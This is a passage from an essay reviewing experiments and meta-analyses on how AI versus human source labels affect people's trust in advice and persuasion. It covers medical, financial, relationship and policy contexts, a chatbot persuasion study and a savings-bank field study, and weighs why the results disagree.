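Spearing and colleagues also tested the authority account more directly by trying to change people's trust in AI. Before reading the article with the ChatGPT byline, some participants read a warning that AI systems can be biased and invent facts. The warning lowered their general trust in AI in both experiments, but it didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the content afterward did, but only the warning and correction together made readers' answers statistically indistinguishable from those of people who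 hadn't seen the misleading article.

If people had accepted the article mainly because they trusted AI, lowering that trust should have reduced the article's influence more. The evidence isn't conclusive, though. In the second experiment, the warning reduced the article's influence by 0.25 standard deviations (*p* = 0.07) and the correction reduced it by 0.36, but the difference wasn't significant. People also knew little about the topic, so they may have become suspicious of the article without being able to tell what was wrong with it.

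### When the style and the label disagree

Researchers can separate the effect of a label from the effect of the writing by showing both human and AI texts under both labels. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, did this with advice to a friend facing a possible breakup. People wrote half of the 100 texts and GPT-4 wrote the rest. In the first experiment, 641 people each rated five texts under a human label, an AI label or no label.

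| Rating of overall quality (1–5) | Human label | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

Readers rated GPT-4's texts 0.39 to 0.49 points higher than the human texts under every label. Changing the label from human to AI lowered ratings by only 0.12 points for the human texts and 0.22 for GPT-4's, and this effect was not significant at the 1% level that Festor and colleagues had set. When both were labeled truthfully, GPT-4's advice scored higher than the human advice.

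GPT-4 had instructions to sound human, and Festor and colleagues picked the texts that earlier readers had judged most human. This made the false labels easier to believe, but the results may not apply to advice that obviously came from a chatbot. The researchers also dropped 288 people who misremembered their instructions, leaving 268 with the AI label and only 155 with no label.

The financial-advice experiment that crossed writing style with label used deliberately recognizable styles. A language model wrote neutral, analytical advice, and the researchers rewrote it by hand in the styles of a certified financial planner and an online forum. They kept the facts, figures and recommendation the same, but independent readers noticed potentially important extra information in five of the eight sets, mostly in the forum versions.

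*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* reports that its 285 participants preferred the planner's style to the AI's on nine of ten ratings. Without any label, they still preferred it on eight, and they rated it 0.60 standard deviations higher on how well it fitted the situation. People may therefore prefer real professional advice to real chatbot advice because of how it reads. A researcher who changed the text and the label together could mistake this for prejudice against AI.

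Correct labels added little to what the style already conveyed. False labels helped AI-style advice more, raising ratings of how well it fitted the situation by 0.42 standard deviations compared with no label, but they did little for advice in the planner's style. AI-style advice could depend more on its label, or the difference may be chance. *Trustworthy FinAInce*, which apparently analyzes the same 285 people, tested directly whether the label's effect depended on the style and found no sign that it did.

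When participants ranked the three styles side by side, only 7% said that the displayed source had influenced them. About a third saw no labels, so the share among those who did was roughly one in ten. But people often don't know what has swayed them, as the Olympic forecasts showed, so this figure is weak evidence of the label's real effect.

### Does the AI label subtract, or does the human label add?

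The table covers the experiments that included an unlabeled group and compares each label with no label. The figure for the human label on policy messages combines the two published comparisons.

| Text and measure | AI label minus no label | Human label minus no label |
|---|---|---|
| Policy messages: change in support (0–100) | +0.11 | +1.15 |
| Comments with fallacies: logic (1–5) | +0.13 | +0.95 |
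| GPT-4's relationship advice: quality (1–5) | −0.17 | +0.05 |
| People's relationship advice: quality (1–5) | −0.08 | +0.04 |
| Financial advice: clarity and fit (standard deviations) | +0.08 | +0.19 (expert) |

The AI label lowered ratings only for the relationship advice, and only slightly. In the other rows, people responded to text labeled as AI-written much as they did to unlabeled text, and any sizable difference came from the human label. Laws that require labels on AI-generated text would mostly leave human writing unlabeled, so, as Gallegos and colleagues point out, the relevant comparison is between the AI label and no label. By that comparison, labels would hardly have reduced the persuasive effect of their messages.

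Reis and colleagues had no unlabeled group, so their result could be a penalty for the chatbot label, a bonus for the doctor label or both. The same ambiguity affects *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), an experiment on moral dilemmas from a *New York Times* advice column. The researchers showed people two answers to each dilemma, one by the columnist, who is a philosophy professor, and one by GPT-4. They gave GPT-4 an example of the columnist's writing so that the styles would match.

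People judged GPT-4's answer more useful than the expert's 53.7% of the time when they didn't know who wrote each answer, and 46.8% of the time when they did. Labeling the answers therefore changed about one choice in 14. But people saw both labels at once, so either the AI label or the expert label could have caused the change.

A third group saw only the dilemmas and chose an AI adviser 27.4% of the time. Meincke and colleagues interpret the rise from 27.4% to 46.8% as a sign that reading good AI advice reduces aversion to it. That may be true, but the third group answered a different question: they said whom they would like to ask, while the others said which answer was more useful. As Meincke and colleagues acknowledge, only the comparison between named and hidden authors isolates the effect of disclosure.

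### One chatbot, two identities

People may care more about who is advising them when they can talk back. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines and asked each to describe a pandemic conspiracy theory they believed. A chatbot then tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

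In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points out of 100 under the AI label and by 12.9 points under the human labels, a difference of 5.88 points (95% interval 2.6 to 9.2). The researchers had expected the AI label to work better, because a machine might seem neutral and nobody loses face by giving way to it. But participants thought the AI was less neutral than the supposed human and felt that it threatened their freedom more, which is hard to reconcile with the machine heuristic.

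To make the human label believable, the researchers also added backstories, delays and occasional spelling mistakes. They gave the chatbot the same instructions under both labels and had a second model rewrite its replies to sound human. But participants who thought they were talking to a student may have written longer or more polite messages, giving the chatbot different messages to answer. Researchers could remove this difference by recording the conversations and showing the same transcripts to new participants under each label, but those participants would not interact with the chatbot themselves.

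The exclusions are a more serious problem. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people from the human group for doubting that their partner was human, leaving 182. The AI group had no equivalent exclusion. People who see through a deception may be harder to persuade, so removing them could have made the human label look more effective. The 87 resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but nobody measured how easily they could be persuaded.

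By a rough calculation, if the 87 people whose data the researchers left out had moved by 7.1 points, as the AI group did, the advantage of the human labels would shrink from 5.9 points to about 4.0. If they had not moved at all, it would shrink to about 1.7. The human labels would still have an advantage in both cases, but its size depends heavily on the excluded people.

An earlier experiment by Boissin and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same method with conspiracy theories of all kinds. According to Ballot and colleagues, it found no meaningful difference between the labels. They suggest that people are warier of AI when the subject is their health, and that opinions of chatbots may have worsened between the two studies.

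### Do people act on their ratings?

Most of these experiments measured what people thought of the advice or said they would do. Reis and colleagues added a small test of behavior by letting participants save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the replies. Although participants had rated the AI's advice lower, 18.5% saved the link to the chatbot and 19.3% saved the link to the doctor. For the doctor and AI together, 22.9% saved the link, which didn't differ significantly from the doctor's share.

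This doesn't show that people would have followed the chatbot's advice as readily as the doctor's. Saving a link takes little effort, and someone can be curious about a chatbot without trusting it with their health. The groups, at 410 people each, were also too small to rule out that the AI label lowered the share of people who saved the link by about 6 percentage points, or raised it by 4 or 5.

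Festor and colleagues describe a study by Rubin and colleagues (2025) in which participants shared an emotional experience and could get an AI's response immediately or wait for a person's. They were willing to wait significantly longer for the person. Because they gave up time, this is better evidence of a real preference than a rating, but it concerns whose sympathy people want, and they might still have taken the AI's advice.

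High ratings don't guarantee influence either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The experimenters told everyone the truth about their adviser. Participants rated ChatGPT about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the human advisers for rationality, trustworthiness and quality of advice.

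Participants donated an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody. None of the differences was significant. The advisers themselves differed, so this isn't a test of labels. ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and the human advisers about 65, which may explain much of the gap in ratings. But when the advisers suggested an amount, the average suggestion was about £36 for both, so people had little reason to donate more after one conversation than after the other.

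The ratings in this experiment and in the one by Reis and colleagues favored opposite sources, but the preference did not carry over to behavior in either. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment with economic games (Babin and Chauhan, 2026) in which people behaved more generously after human advice than after AI advice. But the source made little difference when the advice was to lie.

### Advice at a savings bank

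The best field evidence comes from a large German savings bank, although the advice was recommendations and risk ratings rather than prose. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) approached customers visiting two branches in 2021 and gave them €100 to invest, or not, in each of ten personal loans. They decided once on their own and again after receiving advice. A lottery then chose some to be paid according to one of their decisions.

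The advice came from an AI alone, from a banker who had used the AI, or from the same banker and AI with the AI's role concealed. Among the 130 customers analyzed, final decisions matched advice from the banker and the AI 15.5 percentage points more often than advice from the AI alone, after adjusting for customers' first decisions and other differences.

However, the bankers had sometimes changed the AI's advice, so the two versions differed on six of the ten loans. Yang and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but it is simpler to compare the four loans with identical advice. On those loans, customers' decisions matched the advice 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% of the time when the AI advised alone.

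The comparison with the concealed AI isolates the label better, because both groups received exactly the same advice. Customers followed it about 5 points less when they knew that the banker had used AI, with a 95% interval from 13 points less to 2 points more. In the medical experiments, adding AI to the physician label lowered ratings to the level of AI alone, but at the bank, customers followed a banker with AI much more than AI alone. The descriptions weren't perfectly matched, because customers received an accuracy figure for the AI but not for the banker.

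The bank's customers also gained from following the advice, which was in their financial interest for seven of the ten loans. If the advice had been worse, the same trust in the banker would have cost them money.

In an online follow-up with 87 people, Yang and colleagues gave everyone identical advice and said that the adviser, either an AI or a banker using AI, was right about 70% of the time. Decisions matched the advice 71% of the time with the banker and 65% without, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08) before adjustment for other factors. Participants had also estimated in advance how accurate each kind of adviser would be, and adjusting for those estimates hardly changed the result. Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker's involvement made people trust the advice more without making them expect it to be more accurate. If so, an account of authority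 based only on beliefs about accuracy would not fully explain why people followed the advice.

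## Why do the experiments disagree?

Several teams have pooled the conflicting results to try to explain them. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 comparisons of how people respond to AI and to humans, from 76,142 participants. On average, people responded less favorably to AI, by 0.21 standard deviations. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) found a small and shrinking reluctance to accept AI in 287 comparisons. *Task-specific algorithm advice acceptance* (Kaufmann, Chacon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 122 tasks and found algorithm aversion in 75% of them.

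The results vary widely around these averages. In the statistical output for Zehnle's paper, *Descriptive Statistics*, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.5. If they follow a bell curve, roughly a third of them favor AI. More than half of this variation (56%) is between results in the same article, so differences between research teams can't be the main reason for the disagreement. The same researchers often get different results when they change the task, the label or the question.

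### Capability and personalization

In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Qin, Zhou and colleagues propose that people prefer AI only when they think both that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't call for personal treatment. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as a task that meets both conditions. People resist AI in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis, where they feel that a human can better recognize their unique circumstances.

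The team tested this idea on 442 comparisons from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. According to MIT Sloan, coders rather than participants judged the two conditions, rating how capable AI seemed in each context and how much the context called for personalization. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and humans by 0.50 otherwise.

In a supplementary analysis, Qin and colleagues split the contexts at the median of each rating. Positive numbers mean that people preferred AI.

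| Coders' rating of AI's capability | Little need for personalization | Great need for personalization |
|---|---|---|
| High | +0.20 | −0.36 |
| Low | −0.70 | −0.40 |

The pattern held without the weaker half of the studies, but it leaves much of the disagreement unexplained. Even in the top left cell, the true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.35, so more than a quarter of them should still favor humans.

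The other pooled data support the account's claim about capability better than its claim about personalization. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the preference for humans was 0.53 SDs when researchers described the AI as worse than the human, 0.23 when they described the two as equal, and 0.11 (not significantly different from zero) when they described the AI as better. If the need for personal treatment drives aversion, people should also mind an AI less when it takes account of what is unique about them. The preference for humans was smaller in that case (0.13 SDs instead of 0.24), but the difference was not significant.

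A rating of the context also can't capture which human the AI is compared with, which mattered a great deal in Hou and Jung's experiments. Qin and colleagues don't include the human's expertise among the further moderators listed in their supplement. Zehnle and colleagues coded it and found that people preferred the human by 0.27 standard deviations when the human was an expert and had no preference otherwise. The human was an expert in 81% of their comparisons, so their overall average mostly reflects how people compare AI with experts.

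Differences in whom the AI is compared with can look like differences between tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the task makes no difference, and that people favor AI over a peer by 0.1 SDs and an expert over AI by 0.3. If 90% of medical studies and 30% of estimation studies use an expert, and the rest use a peer, the average preference for AI will be −0.26 SDs in medicine and −0.02 in estimation. A researcher who sorted the studies by task would conclude that people distrust AI in medicine.

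### Objective and analytical tasks

In *Let the Machine Decide*, a summary of research they published in 2019, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann argue that people trust algorithms with objective tasks but distrust them with subjective ones. People tend to believe that machines share humans' capacity for logic but lack emotion and intuition, so they expect algorithms to do badly at tasks that humans approach with feeling. The researchers could change this perception by describing a task as more quantifiable, which made people more willing to use an algorithm for it.

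The second distinction is between analytical and intuitive thinking. According to Wunderlich and colleagues, Kaufmann and Chacon (2026) place tasks on a continuum between the two and propose that people are more open to AI advice on more analytical tasks.

Neither the distinction between objective and subjective tasks nor the one between analytical and emotional tasks explains much of the disagreement in the pooled data. Zehnle and colleagues found a preference for humans of 0.19 SDs on objective tasks and 0.26 on subjective ones, but the difference was not significant. Qin and colleagues had 13 coders rate how analytical and how emotional each context was, and neither rating helped predict when people would prefer AI. Among contexts with little need for personalization, people leaned toward humans on the more analytical tasks (−0.20) and slightly toward AI on the less analytical ones (+0.08),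 although the second figure comes from only 12 samples.

This is compatible with Castelo and colleagues' finding, because they changed how people saw one task, while the pooled analyses compare tasks that also differ in other ways. It suggests that whether a task seems objective can affect the result of an experiment and still explain little of the disagreement between experiments.

The three accounts mostly make the same predictions:

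| Account | Medical diagnosis | Forecasting | Personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective or subjective | AI, if people think that measurable facts settle the diagnosis | AI | Human |
| Analytical or intuitive | AI for interpreting test results, human for clinical intuition | AI | Human |
| Capability and personalization | Human, even if the AI is more accurate | AI, if people think it forecasts better | Human |

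Diagnosis is the most useful test, and the results there seem to depend on whether participants take the role of patient or physician. In Promberger and Baron's study, people who imagined being patients preferred a physician's recommendation, as the personalization account predicts. The physicians in Gaube's study were reading strangers' X-rays, and they used advice from either source about equally. They had no reason to care whether CHEST-AI could account for their own individual characteristics. "Medical diagnosis" therefore covers two contexts, and a coder who gives it a single rating will be wrong about one of them.

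Forecasting and personal advice have exceptions too. Önkal's participants adjusted their stock forecasts more when the advice was labeled as a human expert's. Logg's participants gave an algorithm more weight when they predicted romantic attraction, although they were predicting someone else's attraction rather than their own. It can also be hard to predict results from these accounts. Wunderlich and colleagues couldn't derive a clear prediction for their Olympic experiment, because sports forecasts involve plenty of data and little personalization, but sports are also highly emotional. They suggest afterward that the two influences may have canceled out, which could be true, but the same explanation would fit almost any small effect.

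### How many of the pooled studies hold the advice constant?

Probably only a small minority of the 83 articles listed in the supplement by Qin and colleagues compare identical advice under a human and a machine label. The list includes studies of restaurant robots, voice assistants, automated job interviews, self-driving cars and a scheduling tool for medical residents. Judging by the titles, only about two dozen articles concern advice or recommendations that a person can accept or reject.

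Some of those articles, including the ones by Dietvorst's and Pearson's teams, don't hold the advice constant either. The articles by Logg, Hou and Jung, Vodrahalli, and Prahl and Van Swol include tests of the same advice under two labels, but the supplement doesn't mark which others do.

The pooled averages are therefore good evidence about whether people like the idea of AI doing a job, but much weaker evidence about label effects. An applicant who dislikes an automated interview, for example, isn't deciding whether to believe what it tells them. Someone could easily rerun the analysis using only the experiments that kept the advice constant, and I'd trust that result more than any of the averages above.

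### One opinion, several results

Experiments can produce contradictory results even when people's opinion of a machine stays the same, because researchers ask them different questions. Suppose someone expects errors with an SD of 16 from themselves, 18 from a machine, 24 from a peer and 14 from an expert. If the errors are unrelated, the formula for the best weight gives the following results.

| What the experiment measures | What the person does | How it looks |
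|---|---|---|
| Choice between own answer and the machine's | Keeps own answer | Aversion |
| Choice between a peer's answer and the machine's | Picks the machine's | Appreciation |
| Weight of advice, machine or peer | 0.44 or 0.31 | Appreciation |
| Weight of advice, machine or expert | 0.44 or 0.57 | Aversion |

The choices are all-or-nothing, while the weights differ by only 0.13. A researcher who converts both into effect sizes and averages them is combining answers to different questions.

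Ratings are also hard to compare because a rating of warmth can favor one label and a rating of competence the other. The two large meta-analyses seem to disagree about whether people's attitudes or their behavior are more favorable to AI. Qin and colleagues report that attitudes are. Zehnle and colleagues found a slightly smaller preference for humans in studies that measured behavior, but the difference wasn't significant. When they split attitudes into two kinds, the preference for humans was 0.31 SDs for feelings and 0.11 for judgments such as competence, compared with 0.22 for behavior. This suggests that the comparison between attitudes and behavior depends on how many measures of each kind of attitude a meta-analysis includes.

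Who makes the final decision also matters, and Chugunova and Sele propose sorting the contradictory findings by this factor. They conclude that people readily accept automated support, and sometimes rely on it too much, but resist handing over the decision itself. This fits well with the later output from Zehnle and colleagues, where people preferred humans to AI with extensive autonomy by 0.28 SDs, but to AI with limited autonomy by only 0.05 SDs (not significant). This may be the most useful result for reconciling algorithm aversion with automation bias, because someone who refuses to let a program decide can still accept its wrong suggestions.

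People have to be willing to listen to advice before they can use it. Chugunova and Sele describe a field experiment in which chatbots made sales calls for financial services. The chatbots sold about as much as experienced workers when customers didn't know who was calling, but purchases fell by almost 80% when customers learned at the start that the caller was a chatbot. An experiment whose participants have to hear the advice and then respond by moving a slider would not have found an effect like that.

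Response times are harder to interpret. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), people looking for fractures in X-rays took longer to respond when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's rather than a human's. They may have been reluctant to accept the advice, or they may have checked it more carefully. Bogert's participants, however, were slightly quicker under the algorithm label.

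### The main label experiments side by side

The table lists novices, peers and crowds first, then colleagues and experts. "Errors shown" means that participants saw the adviser make mistakes before the measurement.

| Experiment | Human source | Task | Errors shown | Measure | Source favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues | Other participants | Estimates, forecasts | No | Weight of advice | Machine |
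| Bogert and colleagues | Crowd | Counting people | No | Weight of advice | Machine |
| Hou and Jung | Online worker | Estimates | No | Weight of advice | Machine |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | Average person | Four judgment tasks | No | Revising an answer | Machine on three, human on one |
| Rieger and colleagues | Novice | X-rays | Yes | Trust rating | Machine |
| Dzindolet's group (2002) | Another student | Finding soldiers | Yes | Use of the aid | Human |
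| Cecil and colleagues | New colleague | Résumés | No | Accepting wrong advice | Machine, slightly |
| Hou and Jung | Experts | Estimates | No | Weight of advice | Human |
| Rieger and colleagues | Expert | X-rays | Yes | Trust rating | Human |
| Promberger and Baron | Physician | Imagined operation | No | Stated decision | Human |
| Reis and colleagues | Physician | Medical replies | No | Ratings | Human |
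| Marchand and colleagues | Air controller | Choosing a target | No | Choice of source | Human |
| Gaube and colleagues | Radiologist | X-rays | No | Diagnosis | Neither |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Sports expert | Olympic forecasts | No | Shift toward the number | Neither |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy expert | Policy messages | No | Change of opinion | Neither |
| Berger and colleagues | Industry expert | Call forecasts | Both | Weight of advice | Machine before steady errors, human after |

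Whether the machine was compared with an ordinary person or an expert explains more of the disagreement in this table than anything else. Machines did well against ordinary people. Only Berger's participants favored a machine over an expert, and that was before they had seen it err. The type of task explains less, since forecasting experiments produced every kind of result.

Much of the remaining disagreement seems to come from differences in what the experiments measured. When the human was an expert, people favored the human in ratings, imagined decisions and direct choices, but showed no significant preference in three of the five experiments that measured what they did with a single piece of advice. People may mildly prefer experts but mostly judge advice by its content, or those three experiments may have been too small to detect a preference.

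Some results still don't fit, notably the disuse of the machine in the soldier experiments and the greater trust in machines that Madhavan's participants reported even when the human was an expert. Visible errors may explain the disuse, but Logg and colleagues cite work by Dijkstra in which people still preferred an expert system after seeing it err. There are also only 16 rows, and they differ in at least four ways at once, so they could support several other explanations.

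### Changes over time

Zehnle and colleagues report that aversion to AI has shrunk and approaches zero in the most recent studies. Their estimates by date of publication are below. Negative numbers mean a preference for humans.

| Period | All responses | Judgments | Feelings | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | No estimate |
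| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020 onward | −0.12 | +0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

The first two rows come from only 43 comparisons, so the change around 2020 deserves more attention. A shift toward non-expert human comparators can't explain much of it. Only 83 comparisons used a non-expert, and 300 date from 2020 onward, so at most 28% of the recent ones used a non-expert. The choice of comparator makes a difference of about 0.27 SDs, so such a shift could account for at most 0.08 of the 0.30 improvement.

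The experiments may disagree because people's opinions changed, or because something else about the studies did. In the newest studies, people judged AI about as favorably as humans on average, but still favored humans in their behavior. If that gap between judgment and behavior is real, beliefs about competence don't fully explain the preference.

The newest publications in the analysis are from 2023, so most of the experiments probably took place before chatbots were in common use. More recent experiments don't clearly continue the trend. Wunderlich's participants leaned slightly toward the AI in 2024, while Ballot's, in an article published in 2026, were easier to persuade when the advice was labeled as human.

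The word "AI" also covers very different things across these decades. The articles that Qin and colleagues pooled go back to 2000 and include the contrast detector from the soldier experiments. A participant who reads "AI" today may think of a chatbot they used that morning and assume that the next version will be better, so an old experiment repeated word for word would not be quite the same experiment. Experiments suggest that the expectation of improvement matters. In five studies with 1,167 people, *Preventing algorithm aversion* found that people used an algorithm more when it had a "learning" label. Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025), in *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, found that people's preference for humans shrank when both the human and the AI visibly improved.

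### Samples, methods and missing results

In Zehnle's comparisons, people favored humans twice as strongly when each participant saw both sources as when each saw only one (0.38 against 0.19 SDs). Qin and colleagues also found more favorable responses to AI when participants saw only one source. Seeing both may remind people of what a machine lacks, though Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation whether the advice appeared jointly or separately. Online samples, which made up 58% of Zehnle's comparisons, favored humans somewhat more than other samples did (0.26 against 0.16 SDs), but that difference could be chance.

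Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that aversion shrinks as experiments become more realistic, and that it is partly an artifact of how researchers study it. Their separate tests of each feature of realism offer little support for this. Aversion was slightly smaller in studies with real incentives or behavioral measures, but slightly larger in field settings and with richer materials, and none of these differences was significant. A combined measure of realism might show a trend that the separate tests miss, but only 21 of the 440 comparisons came from the field.

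The meta-analyses even contradict each other, for example on whether people are more averse to robots than to algorithms. Zehnle and colleagues found by far the strongest aversion to robots (0.83 SDs, against 0.24 for algorithms), while Qin and colleagues found that people responded more favorably to robots than to algorithms. The 0.83 estimate rests on just 13 comparisons, so it may reflect the particular studies included more than a general aversion to robots.

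Publication bias is difficult to assess here. Qin and colleagues tested for it in the three groups of contexts where people preferred humans, and the tests based on study size suggested bias in only one. Published results were about 0.8 SDs more favorable to AI than unpublished ones in one group of contexts and about 0.8 SDs less favorable in another. Only two of the 83 articles come from preprint servers, so these comparisons probably depend on very few unpublished studies.

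The usual tests for publication bias detect results missing on one side, such as small studies that failed to find an effect. In this field, both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are publishable findings, and studies in which the label made no difference are the least likely to appear. If journals and authors drop those studies, the average may hardly change and the tests may not detect the problem, but the published experiments will disagree more than the full set would.
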